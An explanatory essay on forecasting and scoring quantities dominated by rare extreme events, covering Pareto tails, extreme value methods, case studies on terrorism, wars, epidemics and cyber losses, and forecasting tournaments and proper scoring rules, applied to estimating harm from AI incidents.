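# Forecasting and scoring quantities driven by rare extreme events, applied to AI incidents

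## Why averages mislead when a few events dominate the total

A handful of very large cases account for most deaths in earthquakes, battle deaths in wars and losses from cyberattacks. The same may prove true of the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) systems do. Forecasting such quantities draws on insurance mathematics, the statistics of extremes and research into how well people judge probabilities. Harm from AI is hard to forecast because the record is short and the technology changes while people are still counting the harm.

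The average death toll of natural disasters depends heavily on a few events. CRED's *Human cost of disasters (2000-2019)* (2020), based on the international disaster database EM-DAT, counts 7,348 disasters in twenty years and about 1.23 million deaths, or roughly 167 deaths per disaster. Three events account for nearly half of those deaths. According to UNDRR, the United Nations office for disaster risk reduction, the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 killed 226,400 people, the Haiti earthquake of 2010 about 222,000 and Cyclone Nargis in 2008 more than 138,000. Without those three, the average falls to about 88. Yearly averages are distorted in the same way. The twenty-year average is about 60,000 deaths a year, but no year from 2011 to 2019 passed 35,000, so someone using only those nine years of records would have estimated a yearly toll far below the long-run average.

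### Incidents, frequency, severity and exposure

The OECD report *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development or use of an AI system led to harm. It lists four kinds of harm: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect basic rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm, including a near miss, is an "AI hazard". An "AI disaster" is a serious incident that disrupts a community or a society and may exceed its capacity to cope. A series of events can also count as an incident, since small harms can accumulate into a serious one.

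Insurers have long split the total harm from such events into parts. One part is frequency, the number of events relative to exposure, which is the amount of use during which they occurred. The Casualty Actuarial Society (2001), an American professional body for insurance mathematicians, writes frequency as F = kC/E, where C is the number of claims, E is the number of exposure units and k is a scale factor that keeps the result readable. If 20 incidents occur among 5 million users and k is one million, the frequency is 4 per million users. Queries or miles driven would work equally well as exposure units. Without a measure of exposure, a rise in incidents is hard to interpret, because use may have risen just as fast.

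Severity is how much harm each event does. Insurers often use the word for the average loss per claim. For example, Werner and Modlin (2016), in *Basic Ratemaking*, divide $18,750,000 of losses by 7,500 claims to get a severity of $2,500. The expected total is exposure times frequency times average severity.

That last factor is where the trouble lies. One more incident adds exactly one to a count, however bad it was, so estimates of frequency settle down fairly quickly. But one more incident can add almost anything to the losses. (The arithmetic also needs a unit. Deaths and dollars add up; violations of rights do not, until somebody decides how to weigh them.)

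### The Pareto distribution and the tail index

In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of very large values falls so slowly as size increases that single events can dominate the total. Formally, that chance eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve, on which each equal increase in size cuts the chance by the same factor.

The simplest example carries the name of Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian economist who studied the distribution of wealth. Let the smallest event that counts have size 1. Under the Pareto distribution the chance that an event exceeds size x is

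x^(−α), for x of at least 1.

The number α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Doubling x divides the chance of exceeding it by 2^α, whether x goes from 1 to 2 or from a million to two million. Each doubling makes exceeding x 8 times less likely at α = 3, but only about 2.1 times less likely at α = 1.1.

The other properties follow from the formula. Half of all events exceed the median, so the median is 2^(1/α). The mean is α/(α − 1) when α is above 1. If we take the largest events that make up a fraction P of all events, they account for a share P^((α−1)/α) of the total. Newman derives this result for wealth in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*.

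| | α = 3 | α = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Median event | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Mean event | 1.5 | 11 |
| Share of events above the mean | 30% | 7% |
| Size that the largest 1% of events exceed | 4.6 | 66 |
| Share of the total in the largest 1% of events | 5% | 66% |
| Chance that an event exceeds 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 160 |

The medians hardly differ. An observer who sees only everyday events would have trouble telling the two cases apart, although the average event is seven times larger in the second and nearly all of that difference sits in events the observer has probably not seen. An index of 1.1 is no freak, either. Newman finds about that value for the fortunes of the richest Americans, which would put 86% of all wealth in the hands of the richest fifth if the same curve held for everyone. (Newman's own exponent is 2.1. Physicists usually quote the exponent of the density, which is one more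 than the tail index, and mixing up the two conventions is an easy way to get a tail badly wrong.)

### Why small samples come out too low

Suppose we record 100 events from the distribution with α = 1.1, whose true mean is 11. In half of such samples, the largest event is smaller than about 92. Only 7 in every 1,000 events are larger than that, but they contribute about 7 of the 11 units of the mean. A sample without any of them has an average of about 4.

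Each event has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being of size 1,000. If the 101st event is that large, it raises the average from 4 to nearly 14. The average then falls gradually as ordinary events follow, until the next large one. A forecaster who relies on the running average will therefore forecast too low most of the time and too high just after a catastrophe.

At α = 1.1, collecting more data helps only slowly. About nine samples in ten have an average below the true mean, whether they contain a hundred events or a million. The shortfall shrinks inversely with the eleventh root of the sample size, so halving it takes about 2,000 times as many events. At α = 3, it would take only four times as many.

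Taleb (2020) makes this problem central to his general attack on the use of averages in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*. He points out that under the "80/20" Pareto distribution, 92% of observations fall below the true mean. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), Cirillo and Taleb fitted a tail with an upper limit to deaths in historical conflicts and computed the mean implied by the fitted curve, which they call the shadow mean. When they included the smaller conflicts, the shadow mean was almost three times the average of the recorded deaths. This result depends on the fitted curve, which could be wrong, but the Pareto distribution would lead one to expect a recorded average below the true mean.

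### A huge total usually means one huge event

Taleb illustrates the difference between light and heavy tails with the heights and wealth of two people. If their combined height is 4.1 metres, each is most likely about 2.05 metres tall. But if they have $36 million between them, most likely one has nearly all of it and the other has around a thousand dollars. Under the normal distribution, the bell curve that describes heights, two independent outcomes that are each three standard deviations above the mean are about 1,800 times more likely than a single outcome six standard deviations above it.

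With a heavy tail, by contrast, a large total is more likely to come from one very large event than from two moderately large ones. For two events from the Pareto distribution with α = 1.1, the chance that one of them exceeds 100 is about 1 in 80, while the chance that both exceed 50 is about 1 in 5,500.

Probability theorists call this the principle of a single big jump. For independent events whose sizes follow a suitable heavy-tailed distribution, the ratio between the chance that the sum exceeds y and the chance that the largest event alone exceeds y approaches 1 as y grows (Foss, Konstantopoulos and Zachary, 2005, *The principle of a single big jump*). This result applies to totals far above what that number of events normally produces, and it covers nearly every heavy-tailed distribution in common use. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) proves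 that the same pattern can appear outside the heavy-tailed class, so one dominant event suggests a heavy tail but doesn't prove it.

An insurer stays solvent by pooling many moderate losses, but pooling can't protect it from a single loss larger than the pool. Taleb concludes that nobody should write an uncapped contract where a catastrophe is possible.

The assumption that events are independent is the weak point in applying the principle to AI. *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) cautions that the principle needs rethinking where events are correlated. If thousands of firms run the same model, one fault can harm all of them at once. Whether that counts as one enormous incident or thousands of modest ones depends on who compiles the incident list.

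### Power laws, lognormals and infinite averages

A power law is a distribution whose tail falls as a fixed power of x, as the Pareto's does. A close alternative is the lognormal, which describes a quantity whose logarithm follows the bell curve. Lognormal quantities tend to arise when many independent factors multiply together. Taleb calls the lognormal one of the strangest things in statistics because it behaves like a light-tailed distribution when its spread is small and like a very heavy-tailed one when its spread is large.

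A lognormal and a power law can give similar probabilities over the range of sizes observed so far but very different ones beyond it. For example, a lognormal with a median of 1 whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 2 gives an event above 100 a chance of about 1 in 94, slightly more than the 1 in 160 from the Pareto with α = 1.1. For an event above a million, the Pareto gives about 1 in 4 million and the lognormal about 1 in 400 billion. The gap opens because each doubling of the size threshold divides the probability of exceeding it by a constant factor under a power law, but by an increasing factor under a lognormal.

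The data are often not enough to determine which curve is right. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew artificial samples from known distributions and found that with about 100 observations or fewer, their test could not rule out a power law even when the data came from a lognormal or an exponential. They then examined 24 real data sets. Seventeen were consistent with a power law, but they found the case truly convincing only for the word frequencies in *Moby Dick*. The severity of wars and of terrorist attacks fitted a power law and a lognormal about equally well. Forecasting catastrophes requires extrapolation, and they warn that curves that fit the data equally well can give enormously different extrapolations.

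Power laws can also have an infinite variance or mean, which lognormals cannot. If α is above 1 but no more than 2, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. The average of a growing sample still approaches the mean, but the usual margins of error are meaningless because they depend on the variance. If α is 1 or less, the mean is also infinite.

A distribution can have an infinite mean even though the average of any actual list of events is finite. Newman explains that each new sample has a finite average, but the averages vary wildly from sample to sample and some are gigantic. The largest of n events is typically around n^(1/α). Ten times as many events make the largest about twice as large when α = 3, but about 18 times as large when α = 0.8. In the second case, the largest event grows faster than the number of events, so the average keeps rising as more events are added.

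Newman's fit to 119 wars between 1816 and 1980 gives a tail index of 0.8, and a power law with an index below 1 has an infinite mean. The true mean is finite, because a war cannot kill more people than exist. But the fit implies that the recorded average is a poor guide to the next century, and that the true mean depends heavily on where the tail drops below the power law.

### Calibration, the Brier score and the log score

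Instead of fitting a curve, one can ask people for probabilities and check them afterwards. Forecasts are calibrated when events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 200 events and 20 of them occur, the forecasts are calibrated at that level. Calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster who gives every event the same long-run average probability can be perfectly calibrated without indicating which events are more likely.

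A scoring rule grades each forecast against the outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and 0.2² = 0.04 if it does not. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, the same forecast scores −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if the event happens and −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if it does not. Lower is better for both scores, though some writers flip the sign. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) cites two public forecasting sites as users of these scores, Good Judgment Open for the Brier score and Metaculus for the log score. For forecasts of a number, the continuous ranked probability score adds up the Brier score over every possible cut-off.

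Both rules are proper, meaning that a forecaster does best, on average, by stating true beliefs. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) also list the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which is not proper. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 10% chance but states a probability of q, the expected absolute difference is 0.1 + 0.8q. This is smallest at q = 0, so the forecaster scores best by denying the risk altogether. The expected Brier score for the same belief is 0.09 + (q − 0.1)², which is smallest at q = 0.1.

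The Brier and log scores, both proper scoring rules, differ most on rare events. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens, their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.9998. Their log scores are 4.6 and 9.2, and a forecaster who had given it a zero chance would get an infinite penalty under the log score.

On a yes-or-no question, neither score depends on how large the event was. Taleb considers it a basic mistake to calculate expected harm by multiplying the chance of exceeding some level by the harm at that level. With a Pareto tail, events that exceed a level K have an average size of K × α/(α − 1), which is 1.5 times K at α = 3 and 11 times K at α = 1.1. Two people using these values of α could agree on the chance of more than 1,000 deaths but differ about sevenfold on how many deaths to expect if that happens.

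### Four views on forecasting extremes

One response is to model the tail separately. Statisticians fit a curve to only the largest events, usually the generalized Pareto distribution (a more flexible relative of the Pareto), and use it to estimate the probability of an event worse than any on record. Taleb thinks that estimating α and deriving the mean from it works better than averaging the data, at least in some cases.

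Others would ask people for probabilities and score their answers. People can consider things that no data set contains, such as a new kind of model or a change in the law, and a proper scoring rule gives them a reason to report the probabilities they believe.

Where no estimate is reliable, Taleb advises limiting exposure by staying out or by taking only risks whose maximum loss is bounded. This requires less knowledge of probabilities, but someone still has to know that the bound will hold.

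A last group would model the causes of a catastrophe by estimating each step that leads to it. Clauset and colleagues offer some support for this approach in their work on statistics, where they recommend looking to mechanisms and theory when the data are not enough to decide between two curves.

The views disagree about whether small failures carry information about large ones. Fitting a tail requires that they do, but in a causal model the worst harm may come through a path that no small incident has ever taken. The views also disagree about whether any score can identify a good forecaster of events that almost never happen. If none can, there is little reason to prefer one expert's probability to another's. Those who would cap exposure have to show that they can choose a cap without implicitly relying on a forecast. For AI, the answers affect what an incident database needs to record,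 and whether a limit on acceptable risk should specify a probability of harm or something easier to observe, such as what a model can do.

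## Estimating the tail from past events

Engineers choosing the height of a dyke may have a century of water levels to go by, but the dyke has to hold against a level that nobody has yet measured. The Dutch handled this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values of a sample and extrapolates beyond them. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) recommends the same approach for epidemics, because the Dutch used it to estimate the highest sea levels rather than the average ones.

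Actuaries have borrowed the method, as have people who study wars, terrorism and epidemics. They all fit a curve to only the largest events. Mathematical theory narrows the choice of curve to a small family, and nobody has to understand what causes the events. Anyone with the same data can repeat the calculation, attach a margin of error and compare the forecast with what happens later. People can seldom avoid assuming a probability anyway, because the height of a dyke or the size of an insurance premium implies some probability of disaster even if nobody has calculated it.

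### Block maxima and the three limit types

The older version of the method divides the record into equal blocks, usually years, and keeps only the largest value in each. De Carvalho and Richards (2026), in *Bridging Heavy Tails and Artificial Intelligence*, trace the theory to work by the statisticians Fisher and Tippett roughly a century ago. The theory's main result resembles the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent values tend towards a bell curve. If the distribution of the rescaled maxima settles into a stable shape as the blocks grow, that shape must belong to one of three types.

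Simple cases show where the types come from. For the Pareto distribution, the chance that the largest of n independent events stays below x is (1 − x^(−α))^n. If we set x = y × n^(1/α), this approaches exp(−y^(−α)) as n grows, which is the Fréchet type. With an exponential distribution, ten times as many events add a fixed amount to the typical maximum instead of multiplying it as they do for the Pareto, and the limit is the Gumbel type. If the quantity has a hard ceiling, more events bring the maximum closer to it, which leads to the Weibull type.

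One formula, the generalized extreme value distribution, covers all three. The chance that a block's maximum does not exceed x is

exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)},

where μ sets the location, σ the scale and ξ the shape. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) sorts the types by the sign of ξ: positive for Fréchet, zero for Gumbel, negative for Weibull. For a power-law tail ξ is 1/α, so the mean becomes infinite once ξ reaches 1. The Gumbel type is easy to misread. The lognormal belongs to it, with ξ = 0, although its tail is heavy by the usual definition, so a ξ of zero is no guarantee of mild extremes.

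The fitted curve gives a return period for each level. *Categorizing and Harmonizing Natural, Technological, and Socio-Economic Perils*, a review of catastrophe modelling, gives the yearly chance of exceeding a level as one divided by that level's return period. A "100-year flood" therefore has a 1% chance of happening in any year, a 26% chance of happening at least once in thirty years, and a 63% chance of happening at least once in a hundred.

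In the International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2024, Barbosa, Chen and colleagues applied block maxima to cyber incidents. Their blocks were country-years from 2012 to 2021, and they included only countries with more than ten incidents a year. The median direct loss that firms reported was about $0.4 million. But by 2021, a country's largest loss in a typical year was $141 million, and one year in ten would bring a loss of about $2.5 billion.

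Using yearly block maxima wastes data because it keeps only the largest event from each year. It drops the second-worst event of a bad year even if that event was larger than anything in the other years, and it reduces a four-year record to four numbers.

### Peaks over threshold

The alternative is to keep every event above a chosen level u, the threshold. The number of events above u, divided by the years of record, gives their yearly frequency. The analyst then fits a curve to the amounts by which those events exceed u. For a large class of distributions, these excesses approach a single family as u rises, the generalized Pareto distribution. Under it, an event that has passed u also passes a higher level x with probability

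[1 + ξ(x − u)/β]^(−1/ξ).

The scale β is in the same units as the losses, and ξ is the same shape parameter as before. When ξ is positive, the formula behaves like a power law with index 1/ξ far above the threshold. It is exponential at ξ = 0. *Spatial extreme value analysis to project extremes of large-scale indicators*, a study of severe weather, explains that a Poisson process, in which events arrive at random at a given rate, connects this method to block maxima. The return period of a loss above x is one divided by the product of the yearly frequency of losses above the threshold and the probability from the formula.

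In an invented example, an insurer has recorded 40 losses above $1 million in four years, and the fit gives ξ = 0.8 and β = $1.5 million. For a loss of $1 billion, the bracket is 1 + 0.8 × 999/1.5, or about 534. Raising that to the power −1.25 gives 0.00039, so about one in 2,600 of these losses should exceed $1 billion. At ten losses a year, that is about one every 260 years.

The tail's shape parameter, ξ, is hard to estimate precisely. Its standard error is about (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of losses above the threshold. With 40 losses and an estimate of 0.8, the standard error is about 0.28, so 0.5 and 1.1 are each about one standard error from the estimate.

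| | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 0.8 | ξ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss exceeded about once in four years | $17 million | $35 million | $79 million |
| Average of losses above $1 million | $4 million | $8.5 million | infinite |
| Return period of a $1 billion loss | 11,000 years | 260 years | 40 years |
| Chance of such a loss within ten years | 0.09% | 4% | 22% |

The three curves differ less than fivefold for losses of the size the insurer has probably seen, but nearly three-hundredfold for the billion-dollar loss. The table holds β fixed, but a fit with a smaller ξ usually has a larger β. Allowing for this narrows the range of return periods for the billion-dollar loss only a little, to roughly 50 to 8,000 years. That range also covers only one standard error. At two standard errors, again with β fixed, it runs from about 15 years to more than 100 million.

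Cutting the standard error to 0.1 would take about 324 losses, or 32 years of records at the same rate. Lowering the threshold would add more losses immediately, but this would improve the estimate only if the smaller losses follow the same curve as the larger ones.

### The Hill estimator and the choice of threshold

If the tail is already a power law, the Hill estimator is a quicker way to get ξ. It divides each event above the threshold by the threshold, takes the natural logarithm of each result and averages them. If four events are 1.5, 2, 4 and 20 times the threshold, the estimate of ξ is 1.37, so α is 1/1.37, or 0.73. If the largest event were 200 times the threshold instead of 20, the estimate of ξ would rise only to 1.95, because taking logarithms reduces the influence of a single extreme event, which can dominate an ordinary average.

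Corral (2020) points out in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* that the Hill estimator always gives a positive ξ, even for lognormal data, because each event above the threshold contributes a positive logarithm. The estimator measures how heavy a power-law tail is, once there are other reasons to think that the tail is a power law.

Every version of the method depends on the threshold u. Ordinary events distort the shape of the tail if u is too low, and too few events remain if it is too high. One common check is to plot the Hill estimate against the number of events included and look for a stretch where it stays level. Another is to plot the average excess over u against u, which should give a rising straight line for a power-law tail with a finite mean. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman prefer an automatic rule that picks the threshold with the smallest maximum gap between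 the cumulative curves of the data and the fit. Corral takes the lowest threshold at which the fit passes a statistical test. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) write in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* that no accepted general method exists, and they used their judgement to choose a value within a range where the estimated ξ barely changed.

### Terrorist attacks and wars

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people in New York, more than five times as many as the next largest attack in the data. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) asked whether an attack of that size was an outlier. They took 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007, removed the New York attack, and drew 10,000 random resamples of the remaining data. For each resample, they fitted a curve to the death tolls of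 attacks that killed at least ten people and calculated the chance that at least one attack in the period would kill 2,749 or more.

The power law, with a tail index of 1.4, gave a 30% chance. Letting the threshold vary between resamples raised the estimate to 35%, with a 90% interval from 18% to 67%. A stretched exponential, whose tail falls faster than a power law, gave 19%, and a lognormal gave 11%. The data were not enough to choose between the curves, but under all of them such an attack was not a statistical outlier. Records ending in 1998 led to much the same conclusion. This example shows the method at its best, because the attacks before 2001 already implied that a far worse one was reasonably likely.

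The estimate still depends on how one groups the attacks. Fitting a separate tail for each type of weapon and adding up the risks gave 56% instead of 30%.

For the decade from 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard forecast a 19–46% chance of another attack of that size if the world continued to see about 2,000 deadly attacks a year. With 400 a year the range was 4–12%, and with 10,000 it was 64–94%. The number of attacks affected the forecast even more than the choice of curve did, and fitting the tail doesn't estimate that number. Deadly attacks had risen from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

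Wars have an even heavier tail. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) examines 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, with battle deaths ranging from 1,000 to 16.6 million in the Second World War. The automatic rule set the threshold at 7,061 deaths, which left 51 wars and gave a tail index of 0.53 (Clauset reports the density exponent, 1.53). Newman's fit to a similar record gave 0.8, and both values imply an infinite mean. Under Clauset's model, a war at least as deadly as the Second World War has a 43% chance of happening in any century and happens once every 161 years on average.

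### Epidemics and the shadow mean

Cirillo and Taleb avoid the infinite mean for epidemics, as for wars, by calculating a shadow mean that uses the world's population as the upper limit of the fitted tail.

The upper limit controls the mean when the mean would otherwise be infinite, but matters little when it would be finite. A Pareto distribution with α = 0.5 and a minimum of 1, cut off at H, has a mean of exactly √H. That mean is 1,000 with a limit of one million, and about 89,000 with a limit of eight billion, roughly the world's population. The data would look the same in both cases, because hardly any sample comes near either limit. At α = 1.5, the mean is about 3 under both limits.

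Cirillo and Taleb applied the idea to 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least 1,000 people. They first transformed the death tolls so that a toll equal to the world population, then 7.7 billion, became infinite while ordinary tolls hardly changed. They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the transformed tolls above about 200,000, about a third of the events, and transformed the result back. The fit gave ξ = 1.62, or a tail index of about 0.62. For epidemics above the threshold, the shadow mean was 20.1 million deaths, compared with a recorded average of 13.9 million. For all 72 epidemics, the shadow mean was 7 million, compared with a recorded average of 4.9 million.

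Cirillo and Taleb then tested the fit by changing every death toll at random by up to 20%, and by leaving out up to seven epidemics at a time. ξ stayed above 1 in both tests. But the estimate is little more than one standard error (0.52) above 1, and they acknowledge that more data could yield a finite mean. Taleb's larger aim is to argue against relying on point forecasts for such quantities at all.

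Corral reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a lognormal fits them just as well. The power law was adequate for the 21 epidemics that killed more than about 360,000 people, but the lognormal was significantly better when smaller epidemics were included. Corral found the same pattern in data simulated from the lognormal, with a power law passing the test for the largest 23 events on average, so the power law's fit to the largest epidemics is weak evidence that the far tail follows one. The estimated tail index also rises with the threshold, from 0.34 at 33,000 deaths to 0.45 at 360,000 and above 1 at the highest thresholds, which happens with a lognormal but generally not with a true power law.

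Corral also doubts that the record is complete. It has only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, but about one every two years after 2000. A history of epidemics in Spain lists ten that are missing from the data, each of which killed more than 10,000 people. Leaving out epidemics at random, as Cirillo and Taleb did, cannot correct for these gaps, because historians are more likely to have missed small epidemics.

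The expected death toll depends heavily on the choice of curve. Corral estimated the expected final toll of an epidemic that has already killed a million people. The 18 past epidemics that got that far killed 21 million on average. The fitted lognormal gives 109 million, and a power law with an index below 1 and no upper limit gives infinity. Corral objects that Cirillo and Taleb's data don't establish a power law, but doesn't conclude that the risk is small. Even a lognormal this wide is dangerous, and simple models of contagion give theoretical reasons to expect a power law with an index of about 0.5 when public measures hold an epidemic near the point where each case causes one more.

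### Cyber losses

Estimates for cyber losses are as extreme as those for epidemics. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites tail indices between 0.6 and 0.7. For banks' operational losses, such as those from fraud and failed systems, the indices range from 0.7 to 1.2 across eight lines of business. Six of the eight are below 1, though only two significantly so. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) adds that one can never be sure a real data set comes from a distribution with an infinite mean. Modellers often avoid the problem by cutting the curve off at some level or tapering it.

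Records of past events are also often incomplete. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, started from 132,126 cyber events collected by the data company Advisen. Only 3,792 of them, fewer than 3%, included both the financial loss and the company details that the analysis needed. Firms have reasons not to disclose losses, so the events with a known loss may not be typical of the rest.

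In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) looked for more data among smaller events, because only four cyber catastrophes, each costing around $1 billion or more, occurred between 2020 and 2024. They used a language model to search insurance claims for incidents that had hit at least two organisations, and found more than 150, linked to over 5,000 claims. The claims did not show full economic losses, so the team measured an incident's size by its number of victims, adjusted for how many claims each year contained.

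A power law with a tail index of 0.74 fit the data, which means an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare. A lognormal fit slightly better, but the difference was not significant. Using the power law, the paper estimated that an event 100 times the size of the largest in the data, the MOVEit breach of 2023, would happen about once in 206 years. The standard deviation of that estimate across resamples was 621 years. The paper put the cost of such an event at about $200 billion and concluded that cyber risk is no worse than other perils that insurers already cover.

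The conclusion is more reassuring than the evidence justifies. The cost figure is based on the assumption that losses are proportional to the number of victims, but the CrowdStrike outage, the costliest event of the period, ranked third by victims. Under the model, an event ten times the size of MOVEit should also happen about once in 28 years. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, such an event would cost $10 billion, and the historical catalogue has nine events of that size since 1998. Henderson and colleagues reply that most of the losses in the catalogue fell before 2005, and that only one later event qualifies if MOVEit's assumed cost is slightly higher. They may be right, but that would mean the older and more recent losses came from different processes.

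### When the process changes

All of these fits treat past and future events as draws from one distribution. For events that people cause, this is the weakest assumption in the method. The published *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) gives the example of a forecaster in 1864 who relies on history alone. No American president had been killed in office, so the forecaster would predict zero such killings over the next forty years, but there were three. Clauset and Woodard themselves think it unlikely that terrorism follows a constant process in the long run. The assumption is even harder to defend for AI, where developers replace their models within months.

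A heavy tail also makes change difficult to detect. Many scholars believe that war became less likely after 1945. Clauset counted ten large wars that began between 1914 and 1939 but only five from 1940 to 2003. He then simulated histories in which the underlying risk of war stayed constant, and about 62% of them contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the later one. The post-war pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years before it could be distinguished from chance. Clauset concludes that a dramatic change is unlikely, but that the record is too short to show whether there was a modest one.

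Modellers reply that the parameters can change over time. Marani and colleagues kept one curve for the severity of epidemics and let their frequency vary. They used 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945 and measured severity as deaths per year relative to world population, which gave ξ = 1.40. The number of epidemics a year varied ninefold. At the rate of recent decades, an epidemic as intense as the Spanish flu of 1918–1920 would occur about once in 400 years, compared with once in 91 years at the rate around 1918 and once in 235 years in a model with a constant rate. If new diseases emerged three times as often as now, it would occur once in 127 years. They chose the period before 1945 partly to exclude epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, so applying the severity curve to the present assumes that modern medicine has not changed the curve's shape.

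Malavasi and colleagues go further with a model of cyber losses in which the frequency of large losses, the scale and the tail index can each depend on a company's characteristics and change smoothly over time. Barbosa and colleagues' estimate of the once-in-ten-years loss rose from $536 million to about $2.5 billion between 2017 and 2021, which is some reason to want this flexibility.

However, each added parameter needs data. *Applications of Extreme Value Theory in Public Health* warns that a model with time-varying location and scale needs at least two more parameters, which can make the intervals very wide when observations are few. A trend in the shape of the tail is the hardest to detect. According to *Time-Varying Tails* (2026), which develops methods for a tail that changes smoothly, earlier researchers could reject a constant ξ for losses on the American stock market from 1963 to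 2012, but could not detect the trend using only the 25 years from 1988 to 2012. Most incident records contain far fewer observations than a daily record of stock prices.

Exposure is easier to allow for, provided someone has measured it. Suppose the 40 losses in the invented case came from a product whose use doubled every year, with a constant number of losses per user. There would have been roughly 3, 5, 11 and 21 losses in successive years, and the next year should bring about 43 rather than ten. The chance of a billion-dollar loss in that year rises from 0.4% to 1.7%, with no change to ξ or β. Counting losses per user corrects the frequency for this growth but leaves the severity curve unchanged, even though wider use may also make the worst loss larger, since a single fault can then reach more firms at once.

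## Asking forecasters for probabilities and keeping score

Where the record is too short to fit a tail, one can ask people for probabilities instead. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has run contests for decades to find out how good such judgements are, and argues that society relies on them anyway. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022), a reply to an attack by Taleb, points out that preparing for catastrophes quickly becomes expensive. No government can prepare fully for every threat that somebody describes, so it has to judge which are more likely, even if nobody writes down a number.

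Tetlock and colleagues imagine an American president in the autumn of 2019 whose intelligence briefings raise the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. A prudent president would presumably act differently at 10%, and would be more likely to act if the briefers had a record of accurate forecasts. Briefers who don't state probabilities have no record of how accurate their probabilities were. Tetlock and colleagues add that pretending to do without probabilities makes it easier for demagogues to dominate the debate.

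With better forecasts, caution also produces fewer false alarms. Illustrative curves based on tournament results compare ordinary forecasters with "superforecasters", people who earned the label through their accuracy in earlier contests. To catch half of the events that happen, superforecasters raise false alarms for 16% of the events that don't, and ordinary forecasters for 31%. To catch 84%, superforecasters raise false alarms for 50% and ordinary forecasters for 67%. How many false alarms to tolerate is a question of values for policymakers.

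### How a forecasting tournament works

In a forecasting tournament, the organisers write questions with a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. Participants give probabilities and revise them as news comes in, and the organisers score the forecasts once the answers are known. IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, sponsored the tournaments that made the method famous. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) describes how five university teams competed in them over four years to give the best daily forecasts on political and economic questions.

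Tetlock and Mellers's team, the Good Judgment Project, won by picking talented forecasters, training them and combining their answers. On more than 400 questions, its average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of the official control group, the rival teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

The question writers aimed for events with a chance between 10% and 90%, such as the fall of the Assad regime in 2013. They wanted to avoid questions so hard that nobody could beat chance or so easy that everybody would be right, and they wanted answers soon so that forecasters could learn from them. The Brier score also works best in this range. If an event has a 30% chance and a forecaster says 10%, the error adds 0.04 to the expected score. If the chance is 0.3% and the forecaster says 0.1%, the forecast is too low by the same factor of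 three, but the error adds only 0.000004.

The tournament record is therefore little evidence of how well people can forecast catastrophes. Tetlock and colleagues accept that sound statistical reasons exist to expect the gains from selecting and training forecasters to shrink towards zero as events become rarer. As of 2022, nobody had tested how quickly the gains would shrink.

### Questions for rarer events

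*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes a redesigned forecasting tournament for such events. Forecasters would choose the cut-offs themselves. Organisers would ask what death toll has a 50%, 25%, 1% or 0.1% chance of being exceeded, instead of asking for the chance of more than a million deaths. The answers trace out an exceedance curve, and forecasters see no list of options that might suggest where the curve should end. The paper also proposes replacing the Brier score with the log score, which penalises errors about rare events more heavily.

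Some researchers want to penalise underestimates of a catastrophe more than overestimates, because underestimates do more damage. Karger and colleagues disagree because such a rule would no longer be proper, so forecasters would have a reason to exaggerate the risk. Policymakers can give extra weight to the worst outcomes after receiving honest probabilities.

Another proposal links distant risks to events that organisers can check within a few years. A "conditional tree" starts with an early indicator and asks how later probabilities depend on it. This also spares forecasters from judging tiny probabilities directly, since three steps with a 10% chance each make an event with a 0.1% chance. To compare indicators, they define an evidence ratio:

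|mean P(X given A) − mean P(X given not A)| ÷ (ε + average spread).

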